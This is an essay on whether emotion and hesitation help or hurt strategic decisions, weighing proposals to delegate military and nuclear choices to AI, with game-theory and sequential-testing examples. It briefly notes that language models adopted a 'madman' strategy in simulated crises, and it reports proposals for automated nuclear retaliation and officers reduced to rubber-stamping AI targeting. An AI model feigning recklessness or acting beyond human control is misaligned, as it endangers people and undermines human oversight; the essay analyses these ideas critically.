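# Emotion and hesitation in strategic decisions, and whether machines do better without them

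## The argument and the terms it depends on

A strategic decision is a choice whose result depends on what other decision-makers choose. A general planning an attack faces one, and so does a shopkeeper considering a price cut that a rival could match. People make these choices while feeling fear of losing, anger at the other side, doubt about the facts, or reluctance to do harm. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) note in *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of psychological research, that a negative view of such feelings has dominated much of Western thought about reason.

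Some military and technology writers conclude from that old suspicion that armed forces should hand more of their decisions to machines. They reason that if fear, anger, doubt and scruples slow people down and spoil their choices, a machine without them should decide faster and better. Handing over a decision or its execution, to a machine or to another person, is usually called delegation. Other writers on strategy reply that people understand an enemy partly through feeling.

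### The case for the machine

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, made the case in three essays published in September 2024. They write about "empowered military AI", meaning AI that itself makes lethal or other high-stakes decisions under high uncertainty. They contrast it with current US policy, "humans with AI", in which the machine advises the person who decides.

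In *Meat Versus Machines*, Hill and Gerras (2024) dispute the belief that intuition gives people an edge no machine can match. They argue that gut feelings evolved for a different world and that emotion and bias often skew them. Experts do better, but only under conditions that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman set out: a regular environment, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback. War seldom offers any of these, and people who make bad decisions in war often die before they can learn from them. For noisy settings, Hill and Gerras rely on the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical formulas predicted outcomes as well as clinicians did, or better.

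The second essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (Hill and Gerras, 2024), argues that keeping people in charge would not help even if they judged better than machines. Sensors and autonomous weapons will require decisions faster than people can make them, and each small delay will make the next decision rest on older information. Hill and Gerras expect people to cope by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings without permission. One Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, an AI-enabled system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval, which left the officer with only nominal control of the system.

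*Beyond Belief* (Hill and Gerras, 2024) adds that Russia and China will probably build such systems whatever the United States does, because they have shrinking working-age populations and reasons to distrust their own soldiers. The essay also quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

In this form, the argument requires only that people do worse than the machine in a fast war, not that the machine be wise. Hill and Gerras call for trials against the best human experts to test this, accompanied by arms control. They are less careful about the likely result. In the first essay they reject only the assumption that human judgment must be superior, but in the third they ask planners to assume that machine superiority in war is inevitable, before anyone has run the trials.

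### Four claims in one

The argument bundles together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Machines decide faster.
2. Machines choose better, in the sense that their choices serve the decision-maker's goals better.
3. Machines make more credible threats. A threat is credible when its target believes that the other side will carry it out.
4. Machines behave with more restraint, because they feel no panic and want no revenge.

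Reacting faster does not mean judging more accurately. A smoke alarm reacts faster than a sleeping person, but it also goes off for burnt toast. Credible threats and restraint can also conflict. A device that always retaliates makes a very believable threat, but it will also retaliate when the warning is false.

Speed has the widest support. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, ranks the relative speed and effectiveness of decisions as the most critical capabilities in military operations. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to be decisive. Neither author wants to remove humans from decision-making. Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, would vary the level of human authority with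 the tempo and keep a person in the loop for decisions that commit a side and could escalate a conflict.

Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, draws a reason for caution from the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, measured progress there by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the totals did not measure the enemy's determination. Faster calculation from those totals would still have given the wrong answer. According to a history that Gallitelli cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

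Kenneth Payne, who studies political psychology and strategy, partly supports the claim about quality, though he is otherwise a critic. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he expects machine advisers to be free of groupthink, confirmation bias, excessive optimism and poor judgment of risk.

None of these writers explicitly argues the third claim, but it draws on Payne's remarks that a machine's resolve does not depend on a psychological anchor and that machines do not readily settle for "good enough". An opponent who cannot hope that fear will make the other side back down has reason to believe its threat. But anger can also make a threat believable, because a furious person may carry it out even at a loss, so removing emotion might weaken a threat. In both cases the threat works through commitment, a step that binds one's own later choice in order to change what others do.

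Hill and Gerras support the case for machine restraint with only one suggestion, that an AI built to be sensitive to human risk may choose more compassionately than a person advised by an AI. Their evidence is a study by Shane Schweitzer and others in which participants judged job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. The study is a reason to worry about people who take advice from algorithms, but it does not show that an algorithm would choose more compassionately. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a fuller case for restrained machines.

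### Which emotion?

Integral emotion comes from the decision itself. For example, a traveller who is afraid of a plane crash drives instead of flying, although driving the same distance is far more dangerous. Incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated, as when a manager who is still angry from a quarrel at breakfast turns down a good job applicant. Lerner and colleagues report that people usually do not notice the carry-over.

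The case against incidental emotion is strong because the emotion comes from something unrelated to the decision, as when anger from a quarrel affects how someone judges an applicant. Integral emotion, which comes from the decision itself, is harder to dismiss. Expected regret can keep a person from reckless bets, and anger can move someone to resist an injustice. Lerner and colleagues (2015) call emotions "sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial" drivers of decisions. A leader in a crisis will feel both kinds at once, and the research helps little there because studies of the two have seldom overlapped, according to Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues (2016) in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*.

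Emotions also differ in how they affect people's sense of risk. Fear comes with uncertainty and a weak sense of control, and frightened people see more risk. Angry people feel more certain, see less risk, and rely more on stereotypes and rules of thumb. Reducing emotion can therefore make someone more or less cautious, depending on which emotion is reduced.

### Without emotion and without hesitation

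Hesitation is delay before acting, and it has at least four sources. A driver may stop at an unmarked fork out of doubt about which road is right, a swimmer may stay on the high board out of fear, and a man may delay out of moral reluctance when a friend asks him to lie for her. A house buyer may put off signing to wait for the information in a surveyor's report. The buyer's delay need not involve any feeling, and calculation alone could justify it if the report might change the decision.

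Lacking emotion and lacking hesitation are different properties. A bank's computer feels nothing, but it can hold a large transfer for 24 hours because a programmer set it to wait. An angry motorist, by contrast, may be out of the car and shouting within seconds.

This matters for the first claim because the bottleneck Hill and Gerras describe is mostly not emotional. Stress makes it worse, but a calm officer with 36,000 targets in the queue would still fall behind. Machines are fast because their processors are fast. Designers can add delay wherever they want, but this reduces the speed that made the machine attractive.

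### Expected value, risk, loss and moral limits

Whether a machine "chooses better" depends on a standard, and the usual one is expected value: the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Suppose a parking ticket costs $3, the fine for not having one is $50, and an inspector comes by 4 percent of the time. Not paying costs 0.04 × $50 = $2 on average, so a driver who looks only at expected value does not buy a ticket.

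Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a riskier one with the same or a higher expected value. The driver who pays the $3 anyway, to avoid the chance of a $50 fine, is risk averse. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone with $60 left until payday has good reason to pay the $3.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A fan who would never pay more than $80 for a concert ticket but refuses to sell hers for $120 treats parting with it as a loss. Payne applies the idea to war, where people cling to what they have and gamble more when they are losing. He thinks AI has neither tendency. A commander without loss aversion might give up a lost hill sooner and lose fewer lives trying to retake it, but might also attack more readily. Payne expects AI to favour the offence, chiefly because of AI's speed and precision. Decisions that are better by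 expected value could therefore show less restraint.

A moral constraint is a limit on what a decision-maker will do that holds even when crossing it would bring a benefit. A customer observes one by returning extra change that the cashier would never have missed. The largest example in strategy is the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons and the revulsion behind it. A large enough gain can outweigh a factor that is merely given heavy weight, but not a moral constraint. A programmer can build both prohibitions and risk aversion into a machine, so a machine without feelings need not simply maximise expected value.

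### Chance and opponents

The parking calculation assumes that the inspector does not respond to what drivers do. While the probability stays at 4 percent, the driver faces only chance. If the inspector notices that drivers on one street have stopped paying and starts to patrol it, the probability depends on what drivers do, and the driver faces an opponent. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, treated this difference as central, writing that in war the will is directed at "an animate object that reacts".

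Much of the evidence that formulas beat experts comes from situations where the person being predicted does not try to defeat the formula, as when a formula predicts a patient's symptoms. An enemy commander would try to defeat it, so Meehl's result supports machine command in war less than Hill and Gerras claim.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the popular version, the side that completes the loop faster wins. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects that this version leaves out what Boyd cared about most, which is how orientation gives observations their meaning. Boyd traced orientation to "genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, and unfolding circumstances". He also held that the fast rhythm of small units must fit inside the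 slower rhythm of higher command. Johnson places emotion within orientation, alongside perception and rules of thumb. A machine may complete the loop quickly and still orient itself badly, especially where past data are scarce, as they are for nuclear war, or where the enemy changes the rules.

Emotion does not appear in the passage Johnson quotes from Boyd, so that part of the argument is Johnson's own extension, though a natural one. He argues from theory rather than experiment, and concedes that automation helps where information is good and judgments are fairly predictable. Sparse data and deception would also cause problems for a machine that had feelings. His objection counts against the claim that machines choose better, but it does not establish how much of any human advantage comes from emotion.

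Payne is more specific about what emotion does. In 2018 he wrote that strategy had so far been the work of "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds", and that nuclear weapons had not changed this because people would still decide on their use. In *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, he explains that emotions help people set priorities that serve deeper motives, and that imperfect empathy helps them guess what others intend. Machines did not work that way. When the Go champion Lee Sedol was losing to the program AlphaGo in 2016, he glanced across the board at a man who was there only to move its pieces. In *Minds Make Strategy* (2021), Payne concluded that AI could predict events in "toy universes" such as poker but was less able to gauge intentions in the open situations of strategy.

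The Engelsberg essay qualifies that contrast. Payne suggests that language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, have absorbed some human psychology along with human language. He cites a study in which anxious wording made a model's later judgments more biased. Payne is sure that these models are not conscious and do not feel. But if anxious wording can sway their judgments, a machine without feelings may still be subject to the influences that using machines is supposed to remove.

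## Theory of threats and promises: when emotion helps a player win

An angry person's threat can be believable, and so can the threat of a machine that retaliates automatically. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, explains why anger and automatic retaliation can have the same effect on an opponent, and when each fails.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose their payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's payoff given first:

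| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Chicken has two obvious ones, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but the drivers have no way of knowing which of them should give way. In a third equilibrium both choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, then

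- swerving gives p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p
- going straight gives p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 11p

A driver is willing to choose at random only if swerving and going straight have the same expected payoff. Setting −p = 1 − 11p gives p = 0.1, so each driver goes straight one time in ten. They crash with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each driver's average payoff is −0.1.

If the first driver locks his steering wheel in full view, the second driver can only choose between −1 and −10, so she swerves and the first driver gets 1. He gains by giving up the ability to swerve. If both drivers lock their wheels, both get −10.

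The lock can work even if the second driver isn't certain it will hold. By the same two formulas, she does better to swerve if she thinks the chance that he will go straight is above 10 percent. The crash is so bad that she can give way even if she believes he is probably bluffing.

The lock helps him only if she knows about it. If he locks the wheel secretly, she still goes straight one time in ten, so his average payoff is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, the same as before. But the chance of a crash rises from 1 percent to 10 percent.

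The advantage also shrinks when both drivers can use a lock. Suppose each decides whether to lock before seeing the other's choice, and they play the random equilibrium if neither does. If the other driver locks with probability r, a driver's expected payoff is 1 − 11r from locking and −0.1 − 0.9r from not locking. These are equal when r is about 0.11. The chance of a crash is then about 2 percent, double what it was without locks, and each driver's average payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2.

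### Anger in the ultimatum game

Anger can commit a player to carrying out a threat. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money will take $1, so a proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9.

Suppose instead that offers below $4 make the responder so angry that she would rather have nothing. If the proposer knows this, he will offer $4, because he keeps $6 that way and would get nothing from a lower offer. Because of her temper, she gets $3 more than she otherwise would, without having to reject anything.

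If the proposer can't tell which kind of responder he faces, his best offer depends on the share of responders who are angry, r. An offer of $1 earns him 9 × (1 − r) dollars on average, while an offer of $4 always earns him $6. If r is above one third, he offers everyone $4, and calm responders benefit because angry ones would have rejected $1. If r is below one third, he offers everyone $1, and angry responders reject it and get nothing.

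*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017), a review of experiments on emotional expression, notes that real responders frequently reject offers below half. In one of Reed and DeScioli's own experiments, people played online for a dollar. Before making an offer, each proposer received a written demand and a short video from the responder, who was actually an actress trained to look angry or neutral. Looking angry raised offers when she demanded 70 percent but made no difference when she demanded 50 percent, presumably because proposers already believed that she would refuse less than half.

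The stakes were tiny, and a minister facing another minister has much more information than one video provides. But the design separates the look of anger from its usual cause, because the actress was following a script and proposers responded to what they saw. Studies of players with brain injuries complicate a separate question, whether a responder must feel angry to reject an offer.

### Schelling, Hirshleifer and Frank

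In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling developed the theory of commitment, which explains how someone can gain by giving up an option. A general who burns the bridges behind his army shows the enemy that it cannot retreat, which may persuade the enemy to retreat instead. A borrower who signs a contract that exposes him to punishment makes it safer to lend to him.

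Schelling saw that a lack of self-control could also make a threat credible. In a passage on deterrence, he wrote that it does not always help to be "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control of oneself". A house seller who flies into a rage at a low bid may get a better price than a calm one if the buyer concludes that she would rather lose the sale than give in. The "rationality of irrationality" is the idea that a person can benefit when others believe he won't act in his own interests.

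Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, applied the idea to emotion in general in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Anger guarantees a threat because an angry person will punish someone even at a loss to himself. Gratitude guarantees a promise because a grateful person will return a favour even when he would gain more by not returning it. Both emotions respond to what the other person has done. Steady hatred would not guarantee a threat well, because someone who expects to suffer whatever he does has no reason to behave well.

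In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gave the example of a man whose $200 briefcase is stolen. Going to court to recover it would cost him $300 in lost earnings, so a thief can safely steal it unless he expects the man to be outraged enough to go to court anyway. Frank argued that natural selection had shaped passions such as rage, love and sympathy partly because they commit people to acting against their immediate interests. For this to work, other people must be able to recognise the passion, and it must be hard to fake, because thieves would ignore outrage if anyone could feign it.

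The ultimatum game shows that a known temper can help a player. Frank also claims that tempers evolved for that reason, which the game doesn't establish, since people might have tempers for some other reason and merely benefit from them when bargaining. Reed and DeScioli, who favour Frank's view, describe the set of studies testing it as small but growing.

Economists are still working out how a threat made only in words could have any effect. A selfish player would carry out a threat only if doing so would benefit them at that moment, and having made the threat earlier does not change whether it would. *Credible Threats* (2025) offers a theory in which spoken threats influence behaviour through the players' beliefs and emotions. It predicts large effects in some situations where standard analysis predicts none.

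### Guilt and loyalty

Promises have the same problem. Suppose an investor can keep $10 or give it to a stranger, in which case it becomes $30. The stranger promises to return $15. If she cares only about money, she will keep all $30, so the investor keeps his $10 and she gets nothing. If breaking her word would make her feel worse than losing $15, she will return the $15. An investor who can see this gives her the money, and they end up with $15 each, so she is $15 better off because she is capable of guilt.

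Schelling pointed out that people who make a threat lose something if it fails, while people who make a promise lose something if it succeeds. The bargaining seller hopes she never has to walk away from the sale, but the stranger with the $30 has to pay because the investor believed her promise. The emotion behind a promise therefore has to last until the person has kept it.

The experimental evidence is weaker for promises than for threats. Reed and DeScioli filmed people talking before they played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates, which benefits the partner, or defects, which earns the player more. People who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate when they saw more smiles. The partners may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. Some other experiments found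 that people do respond to smiles by cooperating.

Loyalty matters most in alliances. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris", meaning risk the destruction of its own cities to defend France. The American commitment was a promise to France and a threat to the Soviet Union, and both needed to believe it. An American president who weighed only American lives on the day of an attack might well have refused to honor it. The allies had to either trust his loyalty or receive some other assurance, such as American nuclear weapons stationed on their soil.

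### Binding a machine

A furious driver in a game of chicken can still lose his nerve at the last moment. A machine with a fixed instruction can commit a player more firmly because it feels no fear. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this to nuclear weapons. The consequences of a nuclear war will not stop an automated launch system unless it has been programmed to consider them. A leader who switches on such a system has in effect thrown the steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz expect this to make the leader's threats more credible, a prediction they tested on British legislators.

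A program is harder for an opponent to see than a steering wheel thrown out of a window. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what would happen if players could see each other's programs perfectly. Each player submits a program that will choose for him, and each program can read the other's text before it acts.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more, so in a single ordinary game both defect and get 1. Now let both players submit this program:

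*If the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Because the two programs' texts match, both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces one that defects, so he gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, which the players can reach without guilt or loyalty.

The same method works for chicken. If both drivers submit a program that swerves when it meets its own copy and otherwise goes straight, both get 0. A driver who submits anything else gets −1 at best. Two ordinary drivers could not rely on both swerving, because each would be tempted to go straight. Binding instructions can therefore support restraint as well as threats, as long as each side can read the other's.

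That proviso is hard to meet. Tennenholtz's simplest program defects against any program that differs from it by even one comma, and two armed forces are unlikely to write identical software. He also assumes that the program each side discloses is the one it will run. A government could show inspectors one program and install another after they left. It would also have good reason to keep the real program secret, because an enemy who knew what triggered the system would know how to deceive it. An angry face is weaker evidence of intent than a verified program, but people can read a face without an inspection treaty.

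### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union came closer than any other country to building such a commitment. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, dates from the late Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Someone had to switch the system on.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
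3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

A human official still had to carry out the last step and could have hesitated or refused, so Perimeter was a less binding commitment than the fully automatic doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. It was also defensive. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain that it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the leadership. They worry that a state could use the same technology offensively, for instance by invading a neighbour and threatening automatic nuclear use against anyone who came to the neighbour's aid.

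The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret for years. This seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent, since locking the steering wheel in a game of chicken helps only if the other driver knows about it. But the system had another use that did not depend on the enemy's knowledge. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, propose that the United States build a counterpart to the Soviet system of that name, because a president would have less and less time to respond to an attack. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. In their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would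 detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct the launch. They credit AI with assessing alternatives "in a thoroughly unemotional manner".

Lowther and McGiffin themselves point out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. People would make their decision entirely beforehand, and no official in a bunker would look at the actual situation. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noticed "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system when reporting the proposal for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but these differences are more worrying.

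Lowther and McGiffin give part of the case against handing nuclear decisions to a machine. They write that AI "is no panacea" and has failed many times. A program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear war that way. They also list alternatives, including forces that could survive a first strike, which would let a president wait until after the attack to decide. They object that this would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership. Still, such forces would deal with the shortage of time while leaving the decision to a person.

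A false alarm is the more serious danger. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States hurriedly turned early-warning radars south, and they were prone to reporting missiles that did not exist. A system without emotions would still choose a response to such false data. It is also unclear how much the system would add to deterrence, since Moscow could not inspect the software and already has to reckon with retaliation from whatever American forces survive. Lowther and McGiffin concede that their main concern is not which option the country picks, though they repeated the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

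### Losing self-control at the brink

Schelling had to explain how a country could threaten nuclear war against an opponent able to destroy it in return. He compared the two sides to mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can dance on the loose gravel until the other gives in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and held that the chance must come from something outside the threatener's control.

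In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that an accident alone does not start a nuclear war. After a collision between aircraft, or even one stray warhead, a leader still has to decide what to do next. If that leader were reliably rational, he would stop short of mutual destruction, and his opponent would have little to fear. Pauly and McDermott think the danger comes from his psychology, because nobody, including him, can be sure how he will choose when he is frightened, humiliated or bent on revenge.

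They distinguish three sources of risk. The first is accidents, which leaders can make more likely by putting forces on alert or sending them close to the enemy. The second is a leader losing self-control. The third is the loss of control over others, such as a local commander with authority to fire, or an adversary whose red line someone crosses unknowingly. Emotion affects all three because a person has to respond to whatever happens.

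Diplomats have sometimes used this uncertainty openly. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq that if it used chemical or biological weapons the American people "would demand vengeance". Each man was suggesting that anger, in his government or his public, might override calculation.

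In the chicken game above, a threat works once the target puts the risk of a crash above 10 percent. Pauly and McDermott explain how such a risk could arise when both drivers want to live. Their account also counts against the claim that machines make more credible threats. A machine built only to maximise expected value would never choose mutual destruction, and an opponent who knew this could ignore its threats. Removing emotion therefore weakens a threat unless a binding instruction takes the place of emotion. The same machine would still give way to another player's threat, without feeling fear, if it estimated the risk at more than 10 percent.

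The historical cases illustrate this theory but do not test it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser have written of a "brinkmanship myth", and some studies find that leaders in crises mostly try to keep control. Pauly and McDermott answer that such studies look for chance in the wrong place. They may be right, but their answer makes their theory hard to check, because few records show what one leader feared another might feel.

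They don't treat loss of self-control as an asset to preserve, either. They recommend two-person rules at every point in the decision chain, longer procedures for checking orders, and hotlines between adversaries. McDermott (2026) later warns that AI and hypersonic missiles increase time pressure and the risk of misperception. Lowther and McGiffin start from much the same time pressure but conclude that a machine should handle more of the decision.

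### When madness backfires

If a real lack of self-control frightens opponents, a leader might try to fake one. President Richard Nixon told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. He called this the "Madman theory". In October 1969 he backed it with a secret alert in which 18 B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew toward Soviet airspace and then circled.

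Nixon's attempt to look unpredictable failed. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, later said that his side knew what Nixon was doing, but could also see him withdrawing American troops, so his stick was getting "smaller and smaller". Dobrynin took the act as a sign of weakness. Pauly and McDermott add that Nixon drank heavily and probably had less control of himself than either he or the North Vietnamese believed. If so, the danger was partly real, but it gained him nothing because his opponents did not see it.

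A threat can be believed and still fail, because the target must also expect to be safer after giving in. Suppose an attack would do a country 100 units of harm and the concession demanded of it would do 3. If a sane enemy would attack with probability 0.05 after defiance and never after compliance, giving in prevents 5 units of harm on average, so the country gives in. If a mad enemy would attack with probability 0.50 after defiance and 0.48 after compliance, giving in prevents only 2 units, so the country does better to resist, even though this enemy is ten times as likely to attack if defied.

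In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus made the first test of the madman theory on a large number of cases, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. Such a reputation harmed general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges before a crisis starts. Within crises, it sometimes hurt and sometimes helped. McManus later corrected a coding error that had affected all her main results, but reported that most of the changes did not alter her substantive conclusions. In a summary for the business school CEIBS, she writes that perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong.

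An article reposted by Tufts University summarises McManus's early findings that a reputation for madness can still help leaders if it concerns one particular issue, or if their aims are extreme rather than their methods. An opponent who gives such a leader what he wants on that issue can expect him to stop. A researcher writing for Responsible Statecraft found in surveys of Americans that a leader who seems mad loses public approval at home, which can weaken his bargaining position abroad. Despite these drawbacks, others still imitate the strategy, and language models have adopted it in simulated crises.

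The actress in the ultimatum game got more money by looking angry on instruction, while Nixon's real lapses of control got him nothing from Hanoi. Both outcomes depended on the disposition the other side could see, whether or not anyone felt it. A machine's lack of feeling therefore does not in itself make its threats more or less credible. For its threats to be credible, opponents would have to be able to check that the machine will act if they defy it and hold back if they comply.

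## Theory of delay and caution: when waiting is worth its cost

Many decisions depend on facts that the decision-maker doesn't know yet, and some of them may become known during a delay. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the new information is to change the choice for the better, and on what is lost by waiting. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who hesitates can lose to one who has locked the steering wheel.

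### One alarm, then a second sensor

Suppose the chance that an enemy missile attack is under way at any given check is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks when there is no attack, and it has just sounded an alarm.

A million such checks would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. The other 999,900 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, so an officer who launched missiles after one alarm would have about a 9 percent chance of responding to an actual attack.

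Now suppose he waits for a second sensor of the same quality. The odds of an attack are about 1 to 10. An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as without one (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so a second alarm multiplies the odds by 990 and raises the probability to about 99 percent. If the second sensor stays silent, the odds fall to about a hundredth of what they were (0.01 ÷ 0.999), and the probability falls to about 0.1 percent.

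All this assumes that the two sensors err independently. If any sunlit clouds that set off one satellite's alarm would also set off the other's, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 9 percent. Sunlit clouds caused the false alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly doubted in 1983. The research institute RAND lists a false alarm in an early-warning system as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

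### What the delay costs

Waiting has a price if the attack is real. Say that failing to respond to a real attack costs 100 units, and that waiting for the second sensor costs 20, because the first missiles would destroy some forces on the ground. The officer has two possible responses. He can launch missiles, in which case a mistake costs 100, or he can get his bombers into the air, in which case a mistake wastes fuel and costs 1. To keep the sums short, assume that either response prevents the whole loss if he makes it at once. After one alarm, the expected costs are:

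| | Launching missiles | Getting bombers into the air |
|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | 91 | 0.9 |
| **Wait for the second sensor** | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| **Do nothing** | 9 | 9 |

The expected loss from waiting is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, plus a little for the chance that the second sensor is wrong. The expected loss from acting at once is 0.91 times the harm a mistaken response would do. So he should get the bombers into the air immediately but hold the missiles back. After an alarm like this one, acting at once is better than waiting only if delay in a real attack would do roughly ten times as much harm as an unneeded response.

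The answer changes if the officer starts from a different probability. In a crisis he might put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 before any alarm, and a single alarm would then raise it to 91 percent. Launching missiles at once would now have an average loss of 9 units, against 19 for waiting, so the calculation favours launching on one sensor. A machine would reach this result without any fear, and it would be badly wrong if the 1 in 100 was too high. If a mistaken launch meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, waiting would again be far better, at 19 units against 91. Somebody has to choose both the starting probability and the loss from a mistaken launch, because no sensor supplies them.

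In a later printing of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives a general rule for such choices, which is to attack if the odds that the other side is attacking exceed the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. The rule compares only attacking and not attacking, but in the example above, the best choice before launching missiles was a third option.

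### How much evidence is enough

Sensors can keep sending data, so the officer also needs to know when to stop collecting it and decide. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a version of this problem in the 1940s. In his sequential test, the observer updates the odds after each observation and keeps observing until the odds pass an upper or lower limit, then decides.

Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails, 60 to 40, and someone has to find out which. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If she stops when one side leads by four, she will be right 84 percent of the time after an average of 13 tosses. Waiting for a lead of eight raises her accuracy to 96 percent but takes an average of 37 tosses.

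Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's sequential test takes fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much time Wald's test saves over a test whose length is fixed in advance. For a steady signal hidden in noise, with both kinds of error equally likely, it cuts the average time by 36 to 75 percent. The saving is 51 percent at 95 percent accuracy and 58 percent at 99 percent. By their formulas, going from 95 to 99 percent accuracy still takes about 70 percent more time with Wald's test, and a signal half as strong takes four times as long.

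Setting the same deadline for every case is therefore a poor rule, whether the deadline is short or long. It is better to hesitate briefly when the evidence is clear and longer when it is mixed. This result applies only partly to missile warning, where a false launch and a missed attack are not equally bad. Doerks and colleagues find that when the two error limits are unequal and very small, the guaranteed saving can shrink almost to nothing.

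Minimizing the number of observations is not always the right goal either, as *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) cautions. Another approach assigns a loss to each observation and each error. The observer then stops when deciding now has a lower expected loss than continuing. The officer with the two sensors made this comparison, and *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) describes it for tests with several hypotheses.

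Psychologists use nearly the same mathematics to describe people. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed, a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of them. *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* lists three quantities that shape the decision:

- the drift rate, which is how quickly the evidence builds up
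- the threshold, which is how much evidence the person requires
- the bias, which is how close to one threshold the person starts

The model is a special case of Wald's test, according to *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate, as a lead of eight does with the coin. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, researchers can change the drift rate by making the dots move more or less coherently, and can change the threshold by asking for speed or accuracy. *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks* explains that the threshold is thought to fall when people are under pressure for speed, so they answer on less evidence.

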